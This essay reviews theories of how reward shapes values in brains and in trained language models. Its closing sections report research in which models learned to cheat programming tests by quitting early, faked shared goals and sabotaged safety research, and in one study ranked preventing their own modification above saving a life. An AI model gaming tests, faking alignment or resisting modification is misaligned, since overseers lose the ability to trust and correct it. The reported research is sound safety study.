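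Some of Marblestone's evidence comes from a 2023 survey of the mouse brain by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found a disproportionate share of the brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. One would expect this variety if evolution had built a detailed set of signals for training the cortex into these regions. But the regions also control body temperature, hormones and breathing, which might require many cell types even if none of them trained the cortex. Other studies he cites identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus for loneliness and for mating. These are good evidence of inborn social drives, but they don't show how the drives train the rest of the brain. Marblestone calls the theory "far from validated in its details".

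The variety of inborn rewards also doesn't determine the number of error signals. Evolution could have specified a hundred rewards, for sweetness, warmth, company and so on, and the brain could add them up before broadcasting a single error. Marblestone could then be right about the rewards and the single broadcast theory right about dopamine. Conversely, a brain could have several separate errors, each about something simple.

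Byrnes does not apply the scheme to today's language models. In essays from 2025 he argued that they get most of their abilities, along with roughly human conduct, by imitating human text. A brain-like system would instead get its goals from a reward function written by its programmers, and nobody yet knows how to write one that would make the system care about people. He therefore wants more research on designing reward functions. Developers also train language models with rewards, so the distinction is partly one of degree, and his argument should apply more strongly the more of a model's behaviour comes from that training. Marblestone adds that if language models turn out to be enough for general intelligence, Byrnes's model of the brain will have little relevance to AI safety.

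### The baby and the juice

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out shard theory in 2022 to explain human values with as few inborn mechanisms as possible. They assumed that the detailed wiring of the cortex starts out more or less random, that the brain constantly learns to predict its inputs, and that reward strengthens the brain activity that led to it. They define a value as any context-dependent influence on decisions, so a weakness for doughnuts counts, as does a commitment to honesty.

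Their main example is a baby who comes to value juice:

1. The baby happens to sip some apple juice. An inborn circuit detects sugar while the baby is hungry and produces a reward. The reward strengthens whatever activity led to the sip, and the baby becomes more likely to reach for a juice pouch when it sees one.
2. By learning to predict what it will see, the baby develops a model of the room. One day the model places the juice behind the baby, who turns round, sees the pouch, reaches and drinks. The reward now strengthens turning round as well.
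3. The baby begins to plan, and favours plans that it predicts will end with juice.

These learned influences make up a juice shard. The baby never got juice by thinking about its sugar-detecting circuit, so the reward never strengthened such thoughts. Pope and Turner use this to explain why most people would not want to stimulate their reward circuits directly, which AI researchers call wireheading. An adult with a juice shard would predict that putting a wire in their brain leads to less juice, and the shard would make them less inclined to do it.

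The same reasoning implies that values depend on context. Many people would ruin their shoes to save a child drowning in front of them but would not send the price of the shoes to save a child far away. Pope and Turner suggest that most of a person's rewards for helping children came from face-to-face encounters, so seeing a child activates the shard more strongly than knowing that one exists.

An overview called *Shard Theory* (2022) suggests that the brain's inborn rule for credit assignment could be crude. The brain might strengthen all activity from the past 30 seconds that was absent just before that period. This would also strengthen irrelevant twitches, but they would not reliably come before later rewards and so would not keep growing stronger. The overview also describes a problem with this idea. People get better with age at working out which of their actions caused a bad result,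 sometimes long afterwards and without new punishment, but an inborn rule shouldn't improve with wisdom.

Shard theory requires the brain to have some form of reinforcement, but not a single reward currency. Pope and Turner wrote that the human reward system offers a range of feedback signals. A juice shard could grow from a prediction error about sugar, while another shard grew from a prediction error about company. They describe shards as bidding for and against plans, and these bids could be settled either by a common scale of value or by learned tendencies to act, like those of the actor in an actor-critic algorithm. The theory therefore doesn't depend on how the dispute over value in the orbitofrontal cortex is resolved.

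Pope and Turner's theory is more vulnerable to the dispute over what a burst of dopamine does. Coddington and colleagues gave mice modest boosts of dopamine after early licking. If dopamine strengthened whatever the animal had just done, the boosts should have increased that licking, but they did not. Pope and Turner left open which learning algorithm the brain uses, so they could accept that dopamine sets the speed of learning and that another signal strengthens behavior. They would then need evidence about that other signal, because most experiments on reinforcement in the brain have manipulated dopamine.

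### Does a trained agent want reward?

Turner applied similar reasoning to artificial agents in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). The essay defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers, for example, reward without pizza to pizza without reward. Turner argued that reinforcement learning does not generally produce such agents. If a programmer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, each press strengthens the computations that found the rubbish and moved it. Thoughts about the button would grow stronger only if they had helped earn the reward.

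One reply is that training selects for networks that get a lot of reward, so it should favour networks that seek it. Turner answered that the same training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies the reward, such as rubbish ending up in the bin. Evolution selected for passing on genes but produced people who mostly care about other things. Turner restricted the argument to agents that don't plan with an explicit model of the world and are trained by policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly according to the reward.

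In 2025 Turner withdrew part of his 2022 argument. Language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already have representations of reward that reinforcement learning can strengthen. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but still doesn't expect it to emerge from ordinary training without some other cause.

Some brain experiments support the idea that a signal can teach an animal without becoming something the animal pursues. Mice learned from dopamine stimulation in the amygdala and in the tail of the striatum, but they would not work for the amygdala stimulation or seek out the striatal stimulation. Other teaching signals do seem to attract animals. Since the 1950s, researchers have seen rats press a lever to stimulate their own reward pathways until they were exhausted, even when they were starving. Turner's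 account can also explain this, because every press strengthens the habit of pressing, so we can't tell from the lever experiments whether the rat wants the stimulation or has merely learned to press.

Seth Herd, who spent 23 years in computational neuroscience, accepts that Turner may be right about simple agents but thinks the conclusion fails for capable ones. People plan important decisions by predicting outcomes and estimating how good they would be. Herd argues that an agent that does this well and can reflect on itself will work out what drives its reward, and is then likely to pursue it. He thinks humans already pursue reward, but badly. Most people say they would refuse to enter a machine that simulated a perfect life, and Herd suggests this is because they picture their family's grief so vividly that it outweighs the pleasure they would have inside.

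The dispute depends on what a planner uses to score an outcome. Suppose a woman has often drunk juice and has never had a wire in her brain, but understands that the wire would produce ten times as much reward:

| Plan | Value learned from experience | Reward she calculates |
|---|---|---|
| Drink the juice | 1 | 1 |
| Have the wire put in | 0 | 10 |

She drinks the juice if she scores plans by the values she has learned, but chooses the wire if she scores them by the reward she calculates. She understands the wire equally well in both cases, so working out what drives reward is not enough to make someone pursue it. Herd accepts that systems will differ in how they behave here. He was answering a forum question, *When is reward ever the optimization target*, which asked for proofs or experiments, and he said his answer was theoretical.

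Neuroscience supports one of the steps. Shuster and Levy's volunteers could value a lottery from its description without having played it, so people aren't limited to the values of outcomes they have experienced. But the lottery paid money, which the volunteers already wanted, so the experiment doesn't settle the matter. The *Shard Theory* overview and Herd both predict that most people will avoid heroin, so drugs don't settle it either. The *Shard Theory* overview says people avoid heroin because their other shards foresee that a heroin shard would take over. Herd says they foresee withdrawal and misery, which lower the total reward they expect.

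Herd has a proposal of his own, which is that human values are largely the output of a critic, the part of a reinforcement learner that estimates future reward. If an AI system had such a critic, its designers might be able to adjust what it values by editing that one part. Of all these theories, Herd's comes closest to needing a single currency. The action prediction errors in the tail of the striatum are awkward for it, since they strengthen a habit without assigning it any value, and a designer who edited only the critic would leave such habits in place. In *Steering subsystems*, Herd similarly argues that it would be simpler to align the part of a system that sets its goals than the whole system. (Byrnes uses the same phrase for the inborn teacher.)

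### Inborn structure and deliberate control

Other critics think shard theory uses learning from reward to explain too much, including how people direct their attention. A student in a dull lecture can decide to concentrate because there is an exam next week, even though nothing in the room makes the lecture attractive. Brain scans suggest that people have one network for noticing what stands out and another for directing attention according to their goals. Shard theory describes the first kind of influence well, since the surroundings activate a shard. To explain the second, it has to treat the student's plan to pass the exam as a shard that can override the others. That is possible, but the theory doesn't predict when a plan will override other shards. Herd adds that people choose explicit goals through a separate process, and that one shard can't hide a complicated prediction from another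 because such predictions pass through conscious thought.

Critics also argue that values depend on brain structure, since a dog raised like a human would not come to value reading or a well-made argument. A defender of the theory replied that brain structure affects values only through an animal's abilities and inborn rewards, so two animals that shared both would develop similar values. This clarification is reasonable, but it concedes much of the objection, because abilities are largely inborn too.

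A third objection comes from genetics. Twin studies find that political attitudes and personality are partly heritable, which seems odd if people learn their values from scratch. Turner replied that mathematical ability is heritable too, although evolution can hardly have encoded mathematics in the genome. Genes could instead affect how quickly a brain region learns or how its neurons first connect. A value can therefore be heritable without being hardwired, but this doesn't show that simple rewards are enough to produce people's values. When a reader asked how such rewards could produce romantic jealousy, Turner didn't know.

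### Values that no reward has built

For example, Pope and Turner wrote that their shard theory rules out people becoming timid when surrounded by tall sunflowers, because no past reward or punishment would have built such a reaction.

Mice are cautious toward new objects, and their past rewards don't seem to explain this easily. If the threat model by Akiti and colleagues is right, and mice expect some danger from any new object, then evolution supplied an expectation as well as a reward. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum also seems to carry a separate teaching signal about threat. Together these findings weaken the claim that values grow from one crude reward.

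In the model, a slightly higher first guess can keep a mouse away permanently. A defender could answer that this bias is a reflex of the kind Pope and Turner allow, and that it concerns novelty in general and not any particular thing. But an inborn bias that determines what an animal goes on to experience is more than a reflex, even if the animal learns the rest.

The rats that craved salt pose a different problem for shard theory. They had never been rewarded for approaching the salt lever, so it is hard to see which shard could have made them do it. Byrnes has cited the experiment in support of his own view, in which a learned circuit predicts that salt is coming and the inborn system scores that prediction by the body's present need. A shortage of salt can then make the predicted salt desirable without further learning. The *Reward Bases* model explains the result in nearly the same way,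 so the experiment favours this family of theories over shard theory but does not favour Byrnes's version in particular.

Action prediction errors are another source of context-dependent behaviour. A habit of turning one way at a certain sound is the kind of narrow, situation-specific influence that shard theory describes, but repetition can strengthen it even without reward.

The discovery of optimistic and pessimistic dopamine neurons makes little difference to any of these theories, because those neurons predict different amounts of the same reward. A juice shard that learned from them might make a gamble on a large glass more likely, but its goal would still be juice.

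### How far separate signals support Byrnes

Byrnes's scheme would lead one to expect separate dopamine signals for threat, actions and nutrients. The closest match in mammals is probably the amygdala pathway that links flavours to calories. Byrnes placed supervised learning partly in the amygdala. The signal there arrives after the flavour and changes what the flavour predicts, as a correction would. It may encode the calories themselves rather than an error, but Byrnes allowed for either.

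Some of his specific assignments have held up less well. Dopamine rises in the tail of the striatum when something bad happens. In 2021 he proposed that this is because the region helps direct visual attention and gets a local reward for finding anything important. For example, the circuit would be rewarded for spotting a lion in the grass, even though the lion is bad news for the animal. Dopamine should then teach the animal to look at threats, but experiments by Menegas and colleagues suggest that it teaches animals to avoid them. Attention may play a part in that avoidance, but a reward for looking would not by itself make a mouse go elsewhere for water.

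Fear learning only partly fits the third job Byrnes described. Tail dopamine during a shock strengthens fear of the preceding tone, as an error signal for too little fear would. But supervised learning also requires a signal for unwarranted fear, and tail dopamine doesn't dip when an expected shock fails to come. The VTA response to missing shocks might provide that signal, in which case two groups of dopamine neurons would share a job that Byrnes assigned to one signal.

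Byrnes's three jobs also leave out errors about neutral events. A reader asked him about the experiment in which Sharpe and colleagues silenced rats' dopamine neurons and the rats failed to learn that one cue follows another. Byrnes replied that sensory areas probably learn to predict without dopamine, and that dopamine may only permit learning in areas that make decisions. He doubted that dopamine could carry the content of such errors, because a rat can learn to predict an enormous number of things but has a fixed set of dopamine neurons. This is a good argument against a separate dopamine signal for every sound, but it doesn't explain why accumbens dopamine changed when Costa and colleagues swapped two familiar sounds that had never led to food.

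None of these recordings tests the claim that the cortex starts from scratch, because that claim is about the learner, not its training signals. Byrnes says that the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly accepts the claim and that evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker and Leda Cosmides probably reject it.

The number of separate signals is also uncertain. According to Marblestone, flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron. Nobody has found anything like Byrnes's dozens to hundreds of private signals in a mammal, and the activity of neurons in the VTA largely rises and falls together, which would make any private signals less distinct. Researchers could test this directly by looking for dopamine neurons that correct a single output, such as salivation. Silencing them should stop an animal from learning when to salivate, but not from learning when to flinch or where to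 find food.

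## Reward signals and learned values in trained AI systems

Reward reaches the connections of an artificial network by a different route than dopamine takes in the brain, and a language model has already learned a great deal before its first reward. Both differences matter for theories about AI that are based on the brain.

### One score, many corrections

The 1997 model of dopamine adjusts each connection using only the broadcast error and the connection's own recent activity, without calculating the connection's effect on the final output. Engineers train most artificial networks by backpropagation, which works backward from the output to calculate how much a small change in each connection would improve the score.

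Suppose a network has two inner units, A and B, which both receive an input of 1. Increasing A's activity by 1 raises the output by 2, and increasing B's activity by 1 lowers the output by 1. The output is 1 too low.

| Connection | Correction from a broadcast error | Correction from backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Input to A | +1 | +2 |
| Input to B | +1 | −1 |

With a learning rate of 0.1, the broadcast raises the output by 0.2 through A but lowers it by 0.1 through B, for a net gain of 0.1. Backpropagation raises the output by 0.4 through A and by another 0.1 through B, where it weakens the connection that was lowering the output.

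A network trained on a single reward can receive billions of different corrections. But these are all meant to raise the same score, so they are more like many errors about one reward than errors about separate outcomes. We can't infer how finely a network can be adjusted from the number of rewards used to train it.

A network can still learn a lot from local errors without backpropagation between layers. In *Temporal-Difference Learning Using Distributed Error Signals*, Guan, Verch and colleagues (2024) built a network in which each layer predicts the value of every action and learns from its own TD error. The layers don't pass errors to each other, but each sends its activity to the layer below at the next time step. On 14 small tasks, including simplified Atari games and simulated robots, the network often did about as well as standard ones. On the five Atari games, it did slightly better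 than the network it was compared with on two and worse on two others. When the researchers removed the downward links or used only one layer, it did very badly on two of the games.

These results are good evidence that brain regions could learn useful things from separate local errors. They are weaker evidence for a single broadcast signal, because each layer had its own error and adjusted its connections according to how much they contributed to it. The experiments also left out the hardest robot tasks, because the network grows quickly with the number of possible actions.

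### What text teaches before reward

Language models start by learning to predict text. Suppose a model gives the next word a probability of 0.5 for "milk", 0.3 for "water" and 0.2 for "juice", and the word is "juice". Backpropagation then starts from errors of −0.5 for milk, −0.3 for water and +0.8 for juice. These add up to zero, as the chocolate and vanilla errors did when a rat got the wrong flavour. This early training therefore resembles learning about neutral events more than learning from reward.

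Reward training comes after a model has learned from text, and it acts on what the model has learned. Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) studied what reward adds in *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*. They trained several language models in a maze made of emoji with no obvious good or bad associations, rewarding the models for reaching one emoji and punishing them for reaching another. The researchers then compared the models' internal activity on the way to each emoji to get one pattern for reward and another for punishment.

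Han and colleagues then added the reward and punishment patterns to the models' activity during unrelated tasks, a technique called steering. With the punishment pattern, models described themselves more negatively, expressed more uncertainty, refused more requests and kept going back over their reasoning. The reward pattern had the opposite effects. The patterns had the same effects in models never trained in the maze, so Han and colleagues conclude that reward training used a scale of "going well" and "going badly" that the models already had.

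The effects largely persisted when the researchers replaced reward with training on examples, so the scale isn't specific to reward. The finding complicates comparisons with a baby that learns to like juice. Unlike the baby, a language model has read what millions of people wrote about what they value before it receives any reward, so we can't assume that reward created a model's apparent attachment to honesty.

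### Is one number enough?

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) argues that maximising a single reward in a rich environment could produce all the abilities associated with intelligence. A squirrel that must find food, for example, needs to see, remember and plan, so one goal can demand many skills. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew and colleagues, 2022) replies that some aspects of intelligence, in animals and machines, require several rewards that the learner keeps separate. It also warns that relying on a single reward makes unsafe behaviour more likely.

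One difficulty with a single number is how to combine goals. Suppose a designer wants an assistant that is both helpful and careful, and training could produce any of three:

| Assistant | Helpfulness | Care |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
| C | 4 | 4 |

If the designer gives the two goals weights that add up to 1, C always scores 4 and at least one of A and B scores 5 or more, so no choice of weights makes the compromise win. But C would win if the designer scored each assistant by the lower of its two numbers, which is also a single score. The example therefore counts more against weighted sums than against single scores in general.

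Changing priorities are a stronger reason to keep rewards separate. A system with separate values for helpfulness and care could change the balance between them without retraining, like the rat with separate values for food and water. *Reward is enough* can accommodate changing priorities by treating the current priority as part of the situation, if the learner can generalise from one priority to another.

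Developers now often train language models with several rewards, for qualities such as accuracy, safety and length, but they usually add these into a single reward before the model learns from them. The practical question has therefore become how to add them without losing information.

### How training merges several rewards

A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has a model attempt the same problem several times. A program scores each attempt, subtracts the group's average score and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. The result, called the advantage, acts like a prediction error, with the group's average as the prediction.

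GRPO gives every word in an attempt the same advantage. If a model writes ten steps and reaches the right answer despite a mistake in the fourth, training makes that mistake more likely along with the other steps. GRPO therefore broadcasts a single number, but across the words of an answer rather than the network's connections.

Dividing by the standard deviation loses information when several rewards are added together. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two attempts and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. The first attempt earns neither reward. If the second earns one, the totals are 0 and 1, and if it earns both, they are 0 and 2. The gap between the totals doubles in the second case, but so does the standard deviation, so the advantages are the same. The model therefore learns no more from an attempt that satisfied both goals than from one that satisfied only one.

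Their alternative, GDPO, normalises each reward separately and then adds the results:

| Totals of the two attempts | Advantages under GRPO | Advantages under GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1.41, +1.41 |
| 1 and 1, from different rewards | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

(GDPO also rescales the advantages across a whole batch of problems, which the table leaves out.)

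GDPO improves the merging of rewards, but it still gives the model one number per attempt instead of separate errors about separate outcomes. In the last row, one attempt earned only the first reward and the other earned only the second, so the two differences cancel. With equal weights, the same happens when two of three attempts earn the first reward and the third earns the second, because the two sets of normalised rewards are exact opposites and add up to zero. Liu and colleagues suggest, however, that GDPO would preserve the differences in this case.

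GDPO did modestly better than GRPO when Liu and colleagues trained a small model to use software tools, with one reward for correct use and another for the right format. Accuracy was 30.2 percent with GRPO and 32.8 percent with GDPO, and the model used the right format 76.3 percent of the time with GRPO and 80.7 percent with GDPO. They also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. This version distinguishes the 0-and-1 case from the 0-and-2 case, but the model trained with it never learned the format, so preserving that distinction is not enough to explain why GDPO works better.

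Another experiment shows that a trained model's behaviour may not reflect the priorities its designers set. Liu and colleagues rewarded a larger model for solving maths problems and for keeping its answers short. Halving the weight on length barely changed how often answers to hard competition problems exceeded the length limit, because short answers were so much easier to learn than correct ones. Rewarding short answers only when they were correct worked better. With GDPO, this raised accuracy on the competition problems from 53.1 to 57.7 percent, while the share of answers over the limit rose from 0.2 to 12.3 percent.

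### "Value" and "dopamine" neurons

Researchers have also looked for value signals inside language models. In ordinary use, a model's weights are fixed, so no activity inside it can be a teaching signal of the kind dopamine may be. During reward training, a separate program calculates the errors and changes the weights. To show that an internal signal also drives learning, researchers would have to alter it during training, as Steinberg and colleagues did with dopamine in rats.

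Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for neurons that track how likely a model is to answer correctly. (A neuron here is one of the numbers that each layer passes to the next.) They trained a probe, a small separate network, to predict from a layer's activity whether the final answer would be right. The probe predicted about as well when they kept fewer than 1 percent of its inputs. They named the neurons that supplied these inputs value neurons.

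Setting the top 1 percent of value neurons to zero in a single layer of a Qwen model cut its accuracy on a maths test from 75.2 percent to between 1 and 37 percent, depending on the layer. Zeroing a random 1 percent had almost no effect. In one layer, zeroing the value neurons lowered scores on three reasoning tests by 16 to 40 points but hardly changed how well the model recalled facts.

The model clearly relies on these neurons for reasoning, but this may not be because they carry value. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the value neurons may overlap with neurons that simply have very strong activity, and they call the intervention results preliminary. The signal is also weak before the model starts to answer. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, value neurons predicted success with an average score of 0.67 across four models and two tests, compared with 0.62 for question length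 alone.

Xu and colleagues then looked for neurons that track TD errors. They estimated the chance of success at the end of each paragraph by having the model finish the solution many times. If the chance rises from 0.3 to 0.8 over a paragraph, the error is about +0.5. A second probe learned to predict these errors and again needed only a small share of the neurons, which the researchers named dopamine neurons. In one example, such a neuron became more active when the model found a key step and less active when it made a logical mistake.

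Using the dopamine probe to choose the best of four candidate paragraphs at each step gave an average accuracy of 72.3 percent across three models, compared with 66.1 percent for a random choice. But the researchers trained and tested the probe only on paragraphs that changed the chance of success by more than 0.3, so its performance on ordinary steps is largely unknown. These neurons resemble dopamine neurons in that their activity correlates with unexpected progress, but the experiments give no evidence that they change the model's weights. The signal concerns only whether an answer will be right, so it can't show how a model compares different kinds of goods either.

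### A sense of being on the right track

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) found a signal with a clearer influence on behaviour. They wrote 300 artificial conversations in which a model tries to guess a hidden rule for rewriting paragraphs, such as "include a dash", and receives +1 or −1 for each attempt. In a paragraph where the model had already worked out the rule, they compared its activity just before and just after it satisfied the rule. They averaged these differences to get a direction in the model's activity, which they called the value axis.

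Outside the game, in a Qwen model with 8 billion weights, activity along this axis was higher when the model judged its answer to a maths problem correct, and fell just before the model wrote something like "Wait" and changed its approach. The activity also influenced the model's confidence. When the researchers increased it, the model expressed more confidence and corrected itself less, and when they reduced it, the model doubted itself more and wrote longer programs with many comments.

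Jiang and colleagues also tested whether training can change what the model assigns high value to. They made 50 copies of the model and trained each to prefer a particular word, such as "grapefruit", over a few others. They never trained the value signal itself. The preferred word produced the highest activity along the axis in 21 percent of trials before training, which is about chance, and in 36.2 percent afterwards. Some of the trained models wrote programs with fewer comments when they had to use their preferred word in variable names, as if the word had made them more confident in the code.

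One control experiment suggests that the signal is not a common currency, even though it spans maths, programming and favourite words. When the researchers raised the signal for one option in a question, the model was no more likely to choose it. They conclude that the axis reflects how confident the model is in its own course, not how desirable an option is. The word experiment also shows that training changes the signal, not that the signal changes what the model learns. Most of the tests used a single fairly small model, and the researchers did not establish whether the axis comes from text prediction or from later training.

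### Consistent choices among unlike outcomes

Better evidence for a common scale comes from making models choose between very different things. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property. They then looked for numbers, called utilities, that could reproduce each model's choices. They allowed for inconsistency by giving each outcome an average utility, μ, and a variance, σ². The chance that a model picks x over y is then

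P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ turns the scaled difference into a probability. For example, if the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should pick the better outcome about 84 percent of the time.

Utilities, numbers that represent how much a model values each outcome, fitted the choices of larger models better. Such numbers require transitivity: a model that prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples violated this rule. Probes could also predict an outcome's utility from a model's activity as it processed that outcome alone, and they did this better in larger models. Similarly, activity in the vmPFC tracks what a person would pay for a snack. The probe results show that a model's activity correlates with value across many kinds of outcome, but not that the model uses this activity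 to choose.

The utilities also imply exchange rates, some of them disturbing. OpenAI's GPT-4o chose as if one life in Japan were worth about ten in the United States, although it might deny this preference if asked directly. Developers are unlikely to have rewarded a model for such a preference. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that models learn shared values from similar training text, since larger models had more similar utilities.

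### Do the preferences hold up?

If a model has one stable scale, its exchange rates should not depend on what it is writing. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, repeated the experiment with 50 outcomes and five newer models. They asked the question both on its own and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script.

The broad ranking of outcomes was similar across the five settings, with an average correlation of 0.96 between the rankings in any two. Saving a life still ranked above receiving money, which ranked above being in debt. But 61 percent of the outcomes changed rank between at least two settings, and exchange rates varied much more than rankings. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the settings was about 2.5 times the lowest. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing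 its own modification above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other settings.

This is stronger evidence against a single fixed scale than against any common scale. A thirsty mouse also trades food for water at a different rate from a hungry one, but it may still compare food and water on one scale. A model writing a Reddit post might likewise weigh outcomes differently, or it might predict what a Reddit user would choose. Trhlik and colleagues say their experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

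Money doesn't seem to provide a stable unit either. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) found that no single stable utility, measured in dollars, could reproduce models' average numerical judgments about people's preferences.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They first measured the preferences of seven models, and the resulting utilities predicted 94 percent of the choices held back for testing. The models then wrote essays, grant summaries, reports on technical failures and translations for a supposed competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund either an outcome the model had ranked high or one it had ranked low. Other models judged the work without knowing which outcome was at stake.

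The work done for a preferred outcome won 51.2 percent of the time, indistinguishable from chance. The models were capable of better work, since what they wrote after a plain instruction to make a strong effort won 76.8 percent of the time. When success would fund something harmful, their work won only 40.5 percent of comparisons with work done for no stated cause. Some consequences therefore affect the quality of a model's work, but its own ranking of ordinary outcomes does not seem to.

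This is a serious problem for treating the measured utilities as goals. In people, we expect a strongly preferred prize to affect effort as well as choice. The models may have ignored a fictional sponsor, or their preferences may influence which action they choose more than how well they carry it out. *AI Wellbeing* offers some support for the second explanation, reporting that, when given the chance, models try to end experiences that are bad for them by several measures, and that these measures agree more closely in larger models.

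### How cheating spreads

Experiments that follow a model through training give the clearest evidence about what reward teaches. In November 2025, Anthropic and Redwood Research published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. The researchers started with a model trained only on text and used invented documents or instructions to tell it about ways to cheat on programming tests. One trick was to make a program quit early so that the test software would count it as a pass. They then trained the model on real programming tasks from Anthropic's own training, where such tricks earned the full reward.

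The model learned to cheat (reward hacking) and also began to misbehave in ways that no reward had encouraged. On one test it pretended to share its developers' goals in half of its responses, and in 12 percent of cases it tried to sabotage research on AI safety. The researchers had given the model the idea of cheating and chosen tasks where it would work, so we can't infer from these figures how often ordinary training produces such behavior.

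The researchers prevented most of this spread by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, a technique they call inoculation prompting. The model still cheated about as often but misbehaved much less elsewhere, even though the reward and most of the rewarded behaviour were the same. A single reward can therefore produce quite different values, depending on how the model interprets the behaviour being rewarded.

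In *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that this also makes sense for people, who can learn how to do a bad thing without becoming bad people, as long as the two remain clearly separate. He expects the method to keep working in more capable models, but not in sufficiently advanced ones. The explanation fits the maze experiment, in which reward seemed to act through a general sense of good and bad that the model had already learned from text. However, neither experiment has traced the spread of cheating to that sense of good and bad.

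*Shallow Beliefs*, a follow-up from September 2026, supports the link between cheating and wider misconduct. In its experiments, misconduct increased when models began to cheat, but not in models that never learned to cheat. Inoculation prompts reduced misconduct to about the level of models that had never cheated.

The researchers then tried to get the same protection by training a model beforehand on documents that described cheating as compatible with good behaviour. The model seemed to accept this. It stated the belief even when the researchers argued against it, and it described its own cheating more favourably. But the belief did not protect it from the wider misconduct. A model's stated values can therefore be a poor guide to what reward training will teach it.

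Inoculation and similar remedies may also leave problems that ordinary tests miss. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that after common interventions, a model can behave well until something in its context triggers misconduct. Shard theory would predict this dependence on context, but so would any theory in which a network learns different responses to different situations.
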